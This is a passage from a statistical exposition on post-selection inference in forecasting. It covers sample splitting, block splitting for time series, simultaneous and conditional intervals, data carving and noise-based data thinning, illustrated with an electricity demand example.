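Stensrud also shows that if a researcher would choose the same analysis in at least a share 1 − ε of repeated samples, selection can change the overall coverage by at most ε. For example, suppose a researcher reports whichever of four outcomes has the largest estimated effect. Coverage is 90.4 percent when the true effects are all equal, but returns to 95.0 percent when one exceeds the rest by four standard errors, because the researcher then picks that outcome in 99 percent of samples.

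These are worked examples with settings chosen to illustrate the problem, so they don't measure how often real studies lose coverage. They do show that moderate selection can lower coverage by only a few percentage points. But their 90 to 93 percent is mostly unconditional coverage, so it isn't directly comparable with the 68 percent coverage for a useless predictor when AIC keeps it. A forecaster choosing among 2,048 models with weak predictors is also much less likely to choose the same model twice than a researcher comparing two models.

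### Validation selection with refitting

Choosing a model by its forecast errors rather than its fit has an advantage for forecasting, since each model is tested on months it has not seen. But refitting the chosen model puts the validation months back into the estimation sample, so the final estimate contains the same chance variation that decided the choice.

A single split into halves is simple enough to work out. As before, the two halves give the estimates *Y* + *D* and *Y* − *D*. The forecaster fits the predictor's coefficient on the first half and keeps the predictor if it lowers the squared error in the second. For a predictor with constant variance, this happens when

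$$(Y+D)(Y-3D)>0.$$

Given the full-sample estimate, the probability of keeping the predictor is therefore Φ(|*Y*|) + Φ(|*Y*|/3) − 1. This is 0 when *Y* is 0, 47 percent when *Y* is 1 and 84 percent when *Y* is 3. The probability rises gradually with |*Y*| instead of jumping at a cut-off as it does under AIC, but the predictor is still kept more often when the estimate is large. When the forecaster keeps the predictor, the usual interval, computed after refitting, has the following coverage.

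| True coefficient, in standard errors | Validation keeps it | Coverage after validation | Coverage after AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 89% | 68% |
| 1 | 46% | 92% | 91% |
| 2 | 67% | 96% | 96% |

Validation distorts inference less than AIC does because its choice depends heavily on *D*, the noise from the order of the data, which is unrelated to the final estimate. The same noise makes validation worse at choosing a model. Validation keeps a useless predictor more than twice as often as AIC does, so a forecaster would report more intervals for coefficients that are really zero.

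An expanding window, such as the one that starts in month 73 of the electricity record, has no equally simple formula, but the final estimate still includes every month used to choose the model. Under a strict split, the final estimate *Y* − *D* is independent of the choice, so coverage stays at 95 percent.

### Forecast intervals that are too narrow

Forecasters usually care more about a prediction interval for next month's demand than about a confidence interval for a coefficient. Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, notes that the most common way to compute prediction intervals is to use theoretical formulas conditional on the best-fitting model. These intervals tend to be too narrow because forecasts of new data are often less accurate than the fit to old data suggests.

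Selection contributes to this by making the noise look smaller than it is. *On overfitting and post-selection uncertainty assessments* (2017) starts from the fact that the selected model must have scored at least as well as the correct one. With AIC, writing SSE for the sum of squared residuals and |*S*| for the number of coefficients in model *S*, this means

$$\text{SSE}(\hat S)\le\text{SSE}(S^*)\,e^{-2(|\hat S|-|S^*|)/n},$$

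where *Ŝ* is the selected model and *S*\* the correct one. With 120 months, this is the 1.7 percent reduction that AIC requires for an extra coefficient. The usual correction for that coefficient restores only about half of the reduction, so the estimated noise variance is too low relative to the correct model's whenever AIC adds an unnecessary one.

For a short list of regressions, the effect on forecast intervals is small. In the electricity example, AIC understates the forecast error variance by 7 percent, which lowers the coverage of a 95 percent forecast interval only to 94 percent. Leeb likewise found that, under suitable conditions, forecast intervals after selection can have close to their stated coverage, even though intervals for the coefficients may be badly wrong.

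Measured shortfalls are much larger. In *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post republished by R-bloggers, Rob Hyndman reports that nominal 95 percent intervals from exponential smoothing models, which forecast from weighted averages of past values, may cover only 71 to 87 percent of outcomes. If the errors are normal, the true error variance would be 1.7 to 3.4 times the stated one. Hyndman lists four sources of uncertainty: the random errors, the estimated parameters, the choice of model, and whether the process that produced the data will continue. The shortfall comes from the sources that the intervals omit, but the coverage figures do not separate their contributions.

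The choice of model can matter a great deal when the candidates disagree about the distant future. Suppose demand follows a random walk, but the forecaster selects a model in which it returns towards a known mean, keeping 90 percent of its deviation each month. With ten years of data these two can be hard to tell apart. One month ahead, starting from the mean, they give the same forecast and the same interval. Twelve months ahead, the selected model has a forecast error variance of

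$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1-0.9^{24}}{1-0.9^2}=4.8\sigma^2,$$

while the random walk's is 12σ². The nominal 95 percent interval then covers 79 percent of outcomes, and at 24 months it covers 64 percent. More precise coefficients would not help, because the error comes from treating a doubtful choice as certain.

One alternative Chatfield lists is to build intervals from a method's past forecast errors. These errors include the effects of a wrong model, to the extent that those effects appeared in the past. But the errors must come from months held out of estimation, and a short record has few months to hold out. With 24 independent one-month errors, an interval from the smallest to the largest covers a new error only 23/25 = 92 percent of the time on average. Raising that average to 95 percent requires 39 held-out months, a third of the electricity record.

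## Selecting on one part of the data and drawing inferences from the other

A strict split usually gives worse forecasts than selecting and estimating on the full record, but it is the simplest way to get valid confidence intervals after selecting a model. For example, the forecaster selects a model using months 1–60, then estimates its coefficients and calculates the usual intervals from months 61–120 alone. In 1974 the statistician Barnard called this approach "one of the most seriously neglected ideas in statistics" (quoted in Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues, 2018, *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*).

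### Why the intervals are valid

Suppose for now that the observations are independent. Call the two parts *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub>, and let M̂ be the model that the forecaster selects from *D*<sub>1</sub>. Once *D*<sub>1</sub> is known, M̂ is simply some fixed model *m*. Knowing *D*<sub>1</sub> also says nothing about the noise in *D*<sub>2</sub>, so the estimate from the second part has the same distribution as if the forecaster had chosen *m* before collecting any data:

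$$\mathcal{L}\left(\hat\beta_{\hat M}(D_2)\mid D_1\right)=\mathcal{L}\left(\hat\beta_m(D_2)\right),\qquad m=\hat M(D_1).$$

An ordinary 95 percent interval therefore has its usual coverage whatever the first part contains, and so also on average. If the selected regression holds in the second part, with normal errors of constant variance, the usual *t*-interval is exact even in small samples, as Lin (2025) shows in *Possibilistic Inferential Models for Post-Selection Inference in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*. With 60 months and three coefficients, the interval is the estimate plus or minus 2.00 standard errors.

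Rinaldo and colleagues stress that the argument holds however the forecaster chose the model, including by graphs and personal judgement, but only if the forecaster doesn't use the second part of the data in the search. If the forecaster dislikes the results from months 61–120 and goes back to look for a better model, those months have influenced the choice and the guarantee no longer holds.

### What the intervals describe

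The interval is for a coefficient in the selected model, which need not be true. Rinaldo and colleagues call the target the projection parameter. For a selected set of predictors *S*, it is

$$\beta_S=\arg\min_\beta\ \mathbb{E}\left(Y-\beta^\top X_S\right)^2,$$

the coefficients of the best linear forecast that uses only those predictors. Suppose the outcome is the square of a predictor, and the forecaster fits a straight line. If the predictor is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best line has a slope of 1. If it is spread evenly between 0 and 2, the slope is 2. A valid interval covers whichever slope applies to the data at hand, although no straight line describes the relationship correctly. The standard errors must also allow for a wrong model, which the default formula in most regression software does not do.

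So if the model selected on the first half omits industrial output, splitting does not help an analyst who wants the effect of last month's demand at a given level of output. The analyst also gets no interval for the effect of output itself.

Rinaldo and colleagues suggest a different target that suits forecasters better, the rise in average absolute forecast error when a particular predictor is unavailable. The forecaster runs the whole selection and estimation procedure on the first part of the data twice, once with all the candidate predictors and once without that one, then compares the two models' errors on the second part. Because both models are fixed by then, the estimate is an average of differences, and the usual confidence interval for an average applies. The normal approximation is also much better than for regression coefficients, where their guarantee requires the number of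 selected predictors to grow more slowly than *n*<sup>1/5</sup>, though they do not know whether a weaker condition would be enough.

### The cost in precision and power

With half the data, each standard error is √2 times as large, so the intervals are about 41 percent wider than if the forecaster had chosen the same model in advance and used all 120 months. Using more months for inference narrows the intervals but makes the selection less reliable.

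The table shows this for the weak predictor from the electricity example, whose true coefficient is three standard errors from zero in the full record. The calculations assume unrelated predictors, independent months, selection by AIC and a 5 percent test.

| Months for selection / inference | Interval width compared with 120 months | AIC selects it | Significant if selected | Selected and significant |
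|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 / 40 | 1.73 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 60 / 60 | 1.41 | 76% | 56% | 43% |
| 40 / 80 | 1.22 | 63% | 69% | 43% |
| 24 / 96 | 1.12 | 47% | 77% | 36% |

The best split uses about 60 percent of the months for inference but detects the predictor only 44 percent of the time, so an even split is nearly as good.

The earlier full-record test, corrected for all eleven candidates, detects this predictor 56 percent of the time. After an even split, the detection rate is 43 percent without any correction for testing several selected predictors, and it falls to 30 percent if AIC also selects two irrelevant predictors and the forecaster corrects for three tests. Splitting is therefore a poor choice when the forecaster has a short list of candidates written down in advance.

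### The inference–prediction trade-off

Splitting the data widens the intervals, and a model selected from only half the data may also be worse. Rinaldo and colleagues call this the inference–prediction trade-off and study it in a simplified problem. Each of 2*n* observations is a list of *D* numbers, one per candidate. The analyst picks the candidate with the highest average and wants to know its true mean. This resembles the first step of a stepwise regression, where the analyst picks the predictor most correlated with the outcome.

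An analyst who splits the data picks the candidate from the first *n* observations and estimates its mean from the other *n*. An analyst who does not split uses all 2*n* observations for both steps, and widens the interval enough to cover all *D* means at once. Let θ be the largest true mean and *Ŝ* the selected candidate. The distance between the reported estimate and θ has two parts:

$$\hat\beta(\hat S)-\theta=\left[\hat\beta(\hat S)-\beta(\hat S)\right]+\left[\beta(\hat S)-\theta\right].$$

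The first bracket is the error in estimating the selected candidate's mean. With splitting, its typical size is at most of order 1/√*n*, whatever the selection rule. Without splitting, it can be of order √(log *D*/*n*), because the highest of many noisy averages tends to be too high. The second bracket is the loss from not picking the best candidate. Rinaldo and colleagues prove that no method can always estimate θ with an error smaller than order √(log *D*/*n*). Since splitting keeps the estimation error small, the loss from not picking the best candidate must sometimes be large.

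The numerical example has 1,000 candidates, only one of which has a mean above zero, and *n* is 50. The split estimate has a larger expected error as an estimate of θ. The next table covers the case where the best candidate's mean is 0.4 and each observation has variance 1.

| | Split, 50 + 50 | All 100 for both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking the best candidate | 35% | 76% |
| Average true mean of the candidate picked | 0.14 | 0.31 |
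| Average overestimate of that mean | 0 | 0.11 |
| Half-width of a valid 95% interval | 0.28 | 0.40 |

Splitting gives an unbiased estimate and can give a narrower interval, but usually for the wrong candidate. If the candidates are independent, the split interval is narrower than one that covers all the means at once when there are ten or more candidates, and wider when there are fewer.

D'Alessandro and Thoresen (2025), in *Methods of Selective Inference for Linear Mixed Models*, compared splitting with three more elaborate methods for regressions on grouped data. They found that with many variables, few methods performed well and basic splitting was the most reliable.

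### Different splits, different answers

When the analyst splits the data at random, a different split may give a different result, as with Ritzwoller and Romano's lasso. Even when the selected model stays the same, the p-values can vary widely. If a predictor's estimate in the full record is three standard errors from zero, then across random half splits its *t*-statistic in the half used for inference varies around 2.12 with a standard deviation of about 0.71. In the middle 90 percent of splits, the p-value ranges from 0.001 to 0.34.

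Meinshausen, Meier and Bühlmann (2008), in *P-Values for High-Dimensional Regression*, call this a "p-value lottery". The p-value from a single split is valid if the analyst commits to that split in advance. An analyst who tries several splits can pick a favourable result, much like a forecaster who searches over split dates. If a useless predictor enters the model in every split, and the analyst tries 20 random splits and reports the smallest p-value, it will be below 0.05 about 42 percent of the time. Readers who see only the reported split cannot tell that the analyst tried others.

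### Combining p-values from many splits

Meinshausen and colleagues use the variation between splits instead of hiding it. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the data at random into two halves.
2. Select predictors on the first half.
3. Fit the selected predictors to the second half by least squares, and multiply each p-value by the number selected. Give every other predictor a p-value of 1.
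4. Repeat this for, say, 50 splits.
5. For each predictor, take the median of its 50 p-values and double it.

The median has to be doubled because the p-values come from the same data and are related in unknown ways. For a useless predictor, the chance that any one split gives a p-value below 0.025 is at most 2.5 percent, so the expected share of such splits is also at most 2.5 percent. The doubled median falls below 0.05 only if at least half of the splits give such p-values. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most 0.025/0.5 = 5 percent. The same argument works for any fixed quantile γ if the analyst divides that quantile by γ instead of doubling the median. The analyst can also search for the best quantile above 5 percent, but must then multiply the result by 1 − log 0.05, or about 4. Meinshausen and colleagues recommend this version because it did better than the doubled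 median in their simulations.

The bound is very conservative in simple cases. If a single predictor enters the model in every split, its median p-value depends almost entirely on its estimate in the full record. The doubled median falls below 0.05 only when that estimate is more than about 3.17 standard errors from zero. For a predictor with no effect, this happens 0.15 percent of the time, well below the 5 percent the bound allows. Combining splits detects more effects than a single split when the true coefficient is above about 4.1 standard errors and fewer when it is smaller.

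In simulations with up to 4,088 predictors and 71 to 100 observations, the combined method usually found slightly more of the relevant predictors than a single split and made far fewer false discoveries. With a single split, the chance of making at least one false discovery often exceeded the intended 5 percent, sometimes by a wide margin. *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020) explains that irrelevant variables look significant in some splits, but seldom in enough to remain significant when the results are combined.

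The combined method also misses most weak effects. With 100 observations, 200 predictors and five equally strong relevant ones, it found 4.9 of the five on average when the signal had four times the variance of the noise, but only 0.02 when it had a quarter of the variance. The adaptive lasso, a selection method that offers no such error control, found 5.0 relevant and 24 irrelevant predictors with the stronger signal, and 2.2 relevant and 12 irrelevant ones with the weaker signal. In a real dataset with 287 DNA segments and 195 candidate binding sites for a protein, the combined method identified one site and a single split identified none.

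### Why combining needs stronger assumptions

Combining splits loses part of the advantage of a single split, because each split may select a different model and the same predictor has a different coefficient in each. The combined p-value therefore has to test the predictor's coefficient in the true model, and this test is correct only if the selected models contain all the relevant predictors. Meinshausen and colleagues assume that selection on the first half of the data includes all of these predictors with probability approaching one, and that it picks fewer predictors than half the number of observations.

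The first assumption is hard to satisfy with weak predictors. AIC misses the weak electricity predictor in 24 percent of 60-month samples, and an irrelevant predictor correlated with it could then look important. *Two-Sample Testing in High-Dimensional Models* (2012) notes that a single split can give a wrong p-value for this reason. According to *High-Dimensional Inference* (2014), a weaker condition is enough, namely that there is a clear gap between large and small coefficients and there are not too many small ones. But economic predictors often have effects of every size, without a clear gap.

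Lin proposes a simpler check, reporting the union of the intervals from all the splits. The union is at least as likely to contain the coefficient as any one of the intervals, provided they all have the same target. But with 50 splits and one predictor, it would be about 2.6 times as wide as the ordinary full-record interval, so Lin treats it as a warning about sensitivity to the split and not as the main result.

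### Dividing a time series

Everything so far relied on the two parts being independent. D'Alessandro and Thoresen point out that when the data contain repeated measurements on the same patients, an analyst can keep the parts independent by assigning all of a patient's measurements to the same part. A single time series can't be split into independent parts this way, because months on either side of the split resemble each other.

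Lunde (2019), in *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series*, shows that splitting can still be valid in large samples if each part is an unbroken block. The forecaster selects a model on the first half and draws inferences from the second. Splitting counts as valid if the distribution of the second-half estimate, given the first half, approaches the distribution it would have if the two halves were independent. Lunde's main theorem requires the following:

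- As the sample grows, the selected model almost always comes from a fixed, finite set.
- Dropping some months from the start of the second half makes almost no difference to the estimate, even if the number dropped slowly increases without limit.
- The dependence between observations fades to zero as the time between them grows.

The forecaster does not have to drop any months, because the gap is needed only in the proof. An estimate without those months would be nearly independent of the first half, and the actual estimate is nearly the same as that one. Averages and least-squares coefficients usually change little when the months are left out. Lunde's counterexample is an estimator that gives full weight to the first observation after the boundary, however long the series, so the influence of the first half never fades.

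Leaving a real gap between the two parts of the data makes the second condition unnecessary, but the forecaster then has to choose the gap's length and loses the data in it. Lunde expects the two approaches to behave similarly in large samples, but did not run the simulations needed to compare them in small ones.

### Why the blocks should be contiguous

Suppose each month's contribution to a coefficient has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous month's, and the correlation halves with each further month of separation. If the forecaster splits 120 months at random into two halves, almost every month used for inference has a close neighbour among the months used for selection, so the averages of the two halves have a correlation of about 0.50. If the halves are contiguous, only the months near the boundary are closely related, and the correlation is 0.01.

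In this example, the dependence between the blocks has very little effect on the inference. If the last month of the first half is one standard deviation above its mean, the expected average of the second half rises by about 0.08 of its standard error. This lowers the coverage of a 95 percent interval by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Dependence within the second half matters far more. The usual standard error treats the 60 months as independent, which makes it only 58 percent of the correct size, so a nominal 95 percent interval covers the true value about 75 percent of the time. Splitting does not fix this, so the forecaster needs standard errors that allow for correlation over time.

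Lunde obtains them with a block multiplier bootstrap. For an average, the forecaster cuts the *n* inference months into shorter blocks and adds up the deviations from the overall mean within each block *l*, giving a sum *B<sub>l</sub>*. The forecaster then draws an independent standard normal number *e<sub>l</sub>* for each block and calculates

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_l e_l B_l.$$

Repeating the draw many times shows how much the scaled average would vary. Months within a block share the same random number, which preserves their correlation. For a regression, the forecaster applies the same step to the averages used to calculate the coefficients. The theory requires the blocks to grow longer as the sample grows, but more slowly than the sample. Sixty months cut into six-month blocks give only ten sums, so the standard error would be rough.

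In *Causal Inference for Unobservable Multivariate Outcomes, with Applications to Brain Effective Connectivity*, Song, Eloyan and Lee (2026) apply splitting to brain scans, which are also time series, when measuring how activity in one brain region predicts activity in another. They cite Lunde for the point that guarantees for independent data carry over to correlated series only under extra conditions.

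### What can be claimed without stationarity

Lunde's result does not require the series to be stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. If relationships change, however, the interval describes only the period used for inference. For a selected model *m* and a second half running from month *n* + 1 to month 2*n*, its target is

$$\beta_{m,n}=\left[\frac1n\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n}\mathbb{E}\left(X_tX_t^\top\right)\right]^{-1}\frac1n\sum_{t=n+1}^{2n}\mathbb{E}\left(X_tY_t\right),$$

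where *X<sub>t</sub>* contains the selected predictors. This is the coefficient that best fits the second half on average. Suppose the effect of industrial output falls steadily from 0.4 in month 61 to zero in month 120, while its variance stays constant. The interval would then be for the average effect of 0.2, although output no longer helps to predict demand in month 121.

Lunde accepts that a model chosen from older data may fit the second half poorly, but treats the validity of an interval as separate from the quality of the model. If history could run many times, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the average coefficient for the second half of their own run. This claim covers only the period already observed and guarantees nothing about forecasts.

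The bootstrap result still requires the variables to have a constant mean, because the forecaster measures each block's deviations from a single average. Electricity demand that grows every year breaks this assumption. The natural remedy is to remove the trend first, but Lunde leaves the effect of estimating a trend to future work. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible first halves, not for each one, and Lunde does not show that it holds uniformly over all possible coefficients.

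### Splitting in time with very few observations

Spruk (2026), in *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit*, takes the opposite approach, making stronger assumptions to get an exact result in small samples. A synthetic control estimates the effect of an event on one region or country by comparing that place with a weighted combination of unaffected ones, called donors. Studies often use the same few years before the event both to choose the weights and to estimate the noise.

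That makes the noise look too small, as in any regression judged by its fit to its own data. In an ordinary regression with 20 years of data and 15 coefficients, the residual variance would be only a quarter of the true noise variance, and with 20 coefficients the residuals would be zero. These figures are only a rough guide for synthetic controls, which restrict the weights. But in Spruk's simulations, conventional 95 percent intervals covered the true effect only 82 percent of the time, even when the affected unit grew in the same way as its donors.

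Spruk divides the years before the event into an early training block and a later validation block. The training years determine the weights. The estimated effect is the average gap between the affected unit and its synthetic version after the event, minus the average gap in the validation years. The interval is

$$\hat\theta\pm\left(B+t_{\nu}\,\hat\omega\sqrt{\frac1m+\frac1v}\right),$$

where *m* is the number of years after the event, *v* is the number of validation years, and ω̂ is the noise estimated from the validation years. The constant *B* limits how far the gap could have drifted without the event, and *t*<sub>ν</sub> is the critical value of Student's *t* distribution with ν degrees of freedom. Spruk also allows a weighted average of the validation years.

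The method removes a level and a linear trend from the validation gaps before measuring the noise. This uses two degrees of freedom, so ν = *v* − 2. The method therefore needs at least three validation years, but with only three the interval is too wide to be useful.

| Validation years | Degrees of freedom | Critical value for a 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 4 | 2.8 |
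| 10 | 8 | 2.3 |

Spruk says a usable critical value requires at least four years. Some weighted averages use up a third degree of freedom, which makes four years the bare minimum.

The interval has at least its stated coverage for any way of choosing the weights that uses only the training years. This holds if the analyst fixes the dividing date in advance and the noise is normal, independent from year to year, and has the same variance before and after the event. Spruk offers wider intervals for limited dependence over time, but four or six years are too few to check how much dependence there is.

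Splitting also cannot determine *B*, because no data show how the gap would have developed without the event. Spruk's preferred version lets the gap follow any straight line and limits only how sharply it can bend. The analyst reports how much bending it would take for the interval to include zero, and compares that with the bending seen when each donor is treated as the affected unit. In a reanalysis of three well-known studies, the interval for the estimated effect of German reunification would include zero only with more bending than any donor showed. For the effect of terrorism in the Basque Country, it would take more bending than most donors showed, and for the effect of California's tobacco control programme, less than most showed.

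## Methods of inference that use more of the data

A strict split excludes the selection months from inference entirely. This is more cautious than necessary, because the forecaster only has to allow for the influence those months had on the choice of model. Some methods select and estimate on all 120 months and adjust the intervals to account for the selection. Others still reserve information for inference, but they discard less of it or split each month's observation into parts instead of assigning whole months to selection or inference.

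### Intervals wide enough for every model

Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Valid post-selection inference*, keep the usual estimate from the selected model but replace the 1.96 in a 95 percent interval with a larger constant *K*. The forecaster finds *K* by simulation:

1. List every coefficient in every model that the search could choose. Each of the eleven electricity predictors appears in half of the 2,048 models, which makes 11 × 1,024 = 11,264 coefficients.
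2. Generate an outcome that is pure noise, and calculate how many standard errors each estimate lies from zero.
3. Record the largest of these 11,264 distances.
4. Repeat many times, and take as *K* the value that the largest distance stays below in 95 percent of the simulations.

Let *t<sub>j,M</sub>* be the error in the estimate for predictor *j* in model *M*, measured in standard errors. Whatever model M̂ the forecaster selects,

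$$\max_{j\in\hat M}|t_{j,\hat M}|\le\max_M\max_{j\in M}|t_{j,M}|.$$

The right-hand side is below *K* in 95 percent of samples, so the intervals in the selected model are all correct at once at least that often. This guarantee holds however the analyst chooses the model, including by personal judgement or after repeated changes of mind. It also holds when the selected model is wrong, because each interval is for the coefficient as defined in that model. The theory assumes fixed predictors and independent normal errors with constant variance. It also requires an estimate of that variance that does not depend on the selection.

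If the eleven predictors are uncorrelated, each has the same coefficient in every model, and *K* is 2.83. Correlation between predictors raises *K*, but never above 4.44, the constant from Scheffé's older method, which covers every linear combination of the coefficients. The intervals are therefore 44 to 126 percent wider than usual, whereas an even strict split makes them 41 percent wider. However, the forecaster can use the full record to choose the model.

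*K* grows as the search covers more models. Berk and colleagues show that it increases at a rate between √(log *p*) and √*p* for *p* predictors, and *Rank-Extreme Association of Gaussian Vectors and Low-Rank Detection* (2013) puts the upper limit at about 0.866√*p*. With 100 predictors, *K* is roughly between 3.5 and 8.7. Limiting the search in advance reduces *K*. If the electricity forecaster considers only models with one or two predictors, there are 121 coefficients instead of 11,264, and *K* cannot exceed 3.53.

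Simultaneous intervals may still cover the mean too rarely in samples where the procedure picks the wrong candidate. In the simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with one truly superior candidate, simultaneous 90 percent intervals covered the selected candidate's mean 98 percent of the time overall, but only 81 percent of the time when the procedure picked the wrong candidate.

### Conditioning on the selection

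A different approach is to work out how the estimate varies across only those samples that lead to the same choice. Among the samples in which AIC keeps one doubtful predictor, the full-record estimate *Y* follows a normal distribution with everything between −√2 and √2 cut out. For a true coefficient *b* and a positive estimate *y* above the cut-off,

$$P_b\left(Y>y\mid|Y|>\sqrt2\right)=\frac{\Phi(b-y)}{\Phi(b-\sqrt2)+\Phi(-b-\sqrt2)}.$$

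The 95 percent interval contains every *b* for which this probability lies between 0.025 and 0.975. Its coverage is exactly 95 percent among the samples in which AIC keeps the predictor. To be significant at the 5 percent level, the estimate has to be at least 2.66 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96.

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *Exact post-selection inference, with application to the lasso*, extended this idea to regressions with many predictors. The lasso picks the coefficients β that minimize

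$$\tfrac12\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. After selection, the forecaster does the following:

1. Refit the selected model by least squares, and write the estimate of interest as a weighted sum η′*y* of the outcomes.
2. Separate the data into this estimate and a remainder that is independent of it.
3. Hold the remainder fixed, and find the range of estimates for which the lasso would have selected the same predictors with the same signs.
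4. Treat the estimate as a normal variable restricted to that range, and calculate the interval as in the AIC example.

The third step is practical because the samples for which the lasso selects a given model with given coefficient signs form a region bounded by flat surfaces. Changing the estimate while holding the remainder fixed traces a straight line through that region, so its allowed values form a single range. *Post-selection inference for L1-penalized likelihood models* (2016) calls this result the polyhedral lemma.

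The method requires an exact description of the selection rule. A forecaster who inspected some graphs and then changed the penalty cannot write down which samples would have led to the same model. Even choosing the penalty λ by cross-validation invalidates the basic version, which treats λ as fixed. By contrast, *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) points out that the simultaneous intervals remain valid with a tuned penalty.

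### Why conditional intervals can be extremely wide

Conditioning on the sign of the estimate as well as on the selection can change the interval greatly. The table gives 95 percent intervals for one predictor with a cut-off of √2, all in standard errors.

| Estimate | Usual interval | Conditional on selection | Conditional on selection and sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | −0.9 to 2.4 | −41.5 to 2.4 |
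| 2 | 0.0 to 4.0 | −0.5 to 3.8 | −4.4 to 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.4 to 5.0 | 0.3 to 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 to 6.0 | 1.9 to 6.0 | 1.9 to 6.0 |

An estimate of 1.5 barely passes the cut-off of √2. If the true coefficient were −20, an estimate above √2 would be almost impossible, but any that occurred would almost certainly lie just above the cut-off, as 1.5 does. An analysis that considers only samples with positive selected estimates can therefore hardly rule out very negative coefficients.

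Kivaranovic and Leeb (2018), in *On the length of post-model-selection confidence intervals conditional on polyhedral constraints*, prove that the expected length of the lasso interval conditional on signs is always infinite. When the estimate lies a small distance δ from the end of its allowed range, the interval's length is close to 3.66/δ standard errors. The estimate's probability density does not fall to zero at that end, so the average length involves the integral of 1/δ down to zero, which is infinite. Any one interval is finite and may well be short, but long ones are not rare enough to ignore, since the 99.9th percentile of length is about ten times the 99th.

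Intervals that condition only on selection have limited length in the AIC example because the estimate can be arbitrarily large in either direction. Kivaranovic and Leeb find that dropping the condition on signs also helps when the lasso selects a single predictor. In their simulations with 100 observations, however, the expected length was still usually infinite unless the lasso kept almost all the predictors or almost none. *More powerful post-selection inference, with application to the Lasso* (2018) illustrates another way to condition on less, which is to require only that the lasso selects the predictor of interest, whatever else it selects. This widens the allowed range for the estimate.

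### Data carving

Data carving combines a split with conditional inference. The forecaster selects a model on months 1–60, as in a strict split, but estimates its coefficients from all 120 months and adjusts the interval to account for the first half's role in the selection. Carving therefore discards only the information used to select the model, whereas a strict split discards the whole first half after selection.

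In the earlier notation, AIC applied to the first half of the record keeps the predictor if |*Y* + *D*| > 2. Carving uses the distribution of the full-record estimate *Y* among samples that meet this condition. The next table compares the methods for the weak electricity predictor, under the same assumptions as the earlier table for strict splits.

| Method | AIC selects it | Significant if selected | Selected and significant |
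|---|---|---|---|
| Strict split, 60 months each | 76% | 56% | 43% |
| Data carving, selection on 60 months | 76% | 79% | 60% |
| Conditional inference, selection on 120 months | 94% | 67% | 63% |
| Simultaneous intervals, selection on 120 months | 94% | 60% | 57% |

Only the simultaneous intervals correct for testing several selected predictors, so their 57 percent is the more impressive figure if AIC has also selected some irrelevant ones.

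Carving also prevents the extremely wide intervals that can result from selecting on all the data, because the second half plays no part in the choice and its information about the coefficient is always available. Suppose the full-record estimate is 1.5 and the forecaster conditions on a positive sign. Selecting on all the data gives an interval from −41.5 to 2.4, while selecting on half and carving gives one from −2.3 to 2.8.

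Neufeld and colleagues report a proof that carving is strictly more powerful than an ordinary split with the same selection data. Its main drawback is that it is hard to implement, because the forecaster needs the distribution of the full-record estimate given the model chosen on the first half. That distribution differs for every selection rule, and there is little ready-made software.

### Dividing each observation with noise

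The two half-sample estimates are *Y* + *D* and *Y* − *D*, and they are independent. A forecaster can create the same structure within a single observation by adding artificial noise. Let *Y* now be one month's demand, normal with mean μ and known variance σ², and let *W* be independent normal noise with mean zero and the same variance. Then

$$\text{Cov}(Y+W,\;Y-W)=\text{Var}(Y)-\text{Var}(W)=\sigma^2-\sigma^2=0.$$

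The sum and difference of demand and the random draw are jointly normal with zero covariance, so they are independent. Each has mean μ and variance 2σ². If demand is 101 and the random draw is 3, the forecaster uses 104 to select the model and 98 to estimate it. Doing this for every month, with a fresh draw each time, produces two complete 120-month records. The forecaster can use any selection rule on the first record, including informal exploration, and ordinary intervals computed from the second are valid.

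*Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (Rasines and Young, 2021) studies a more general version in which the noise *W* has variance γσ². The two records are then *Y* + *W* and *Y* − *W*/γ, with variances (1 + γ)σ² and (1 + 1/γ)σ². With γ = 1, the final intervals are 41 percent wider than if the forecaster had fixed the model in advance, the same as with an even split. With γ = ½, selection receives two thirds of the information, and the intervals are 73 percent wider than with a model fixed in advance.

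Adding noise has an advantage over splitting by month because both records keep every month's predictor values. Suppose a heatwave raised demand in 6 of the 120 months. A random half contains none of these months 1.4 percent of the time, which makes the heatwave effect impossible to estimate, and often contains only one or two. Adding noise always leaves as much information about the effect for inference as three heatwave months would provide. For normal linear regressions with known variance, Rasines and Young prove that dividing the data with noise gives shorter intervals on average than the corresponding random split, although a lucky split can give shorter ones.

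The method depends on knowing σ². If the forecaster uses noise with variance τ² instead, the two records have a correlation of (σ² − τ²)/(σ² + τ²). Underestimating the variance by 7 percent, as AIC does in the electricity example, gives a correlation of only 0.04, but underestimating it by half gives 0.33. When the records are correlated, the selected model partly reflects the noise in the data used for inference. Rasines and Young suggest estimating σ² from the regression with all the predictors when they are few relative to the sample size.

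### Thinning, fission and randomized selection

Data thinning extends the idea beyond normal data. For normal data, the forecaster multiplies each observation by a fraction ε, adds noise with variance ε(1 − ε)σ², then subtracts the result from the original observation and keeps the difference for inference. With ε = ½, this is the *Y* + *W* and *Y* − *W* method divided by two. For counts that follow a Poisson distribution, such as monthly power cuts, the forecaster can assign each event at random to one of two parts, and the two counts are independent. Neufeld and colleagues list several other distributions that allow thinning.

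Some data, such as a single yes-or-no outcome, cannot be thinned into two independent parts that both carry information. Data fission allows the parts to be dependent, provided that the analyst can write down the distribution of the second given the first. Inference then uses that conditional distribution, whatever the selection rule was. But the coefficient of interest can enter this distribution in a complicated way that standard software does not handle, and the analyst has less control than with thinning over how much information each part receives.

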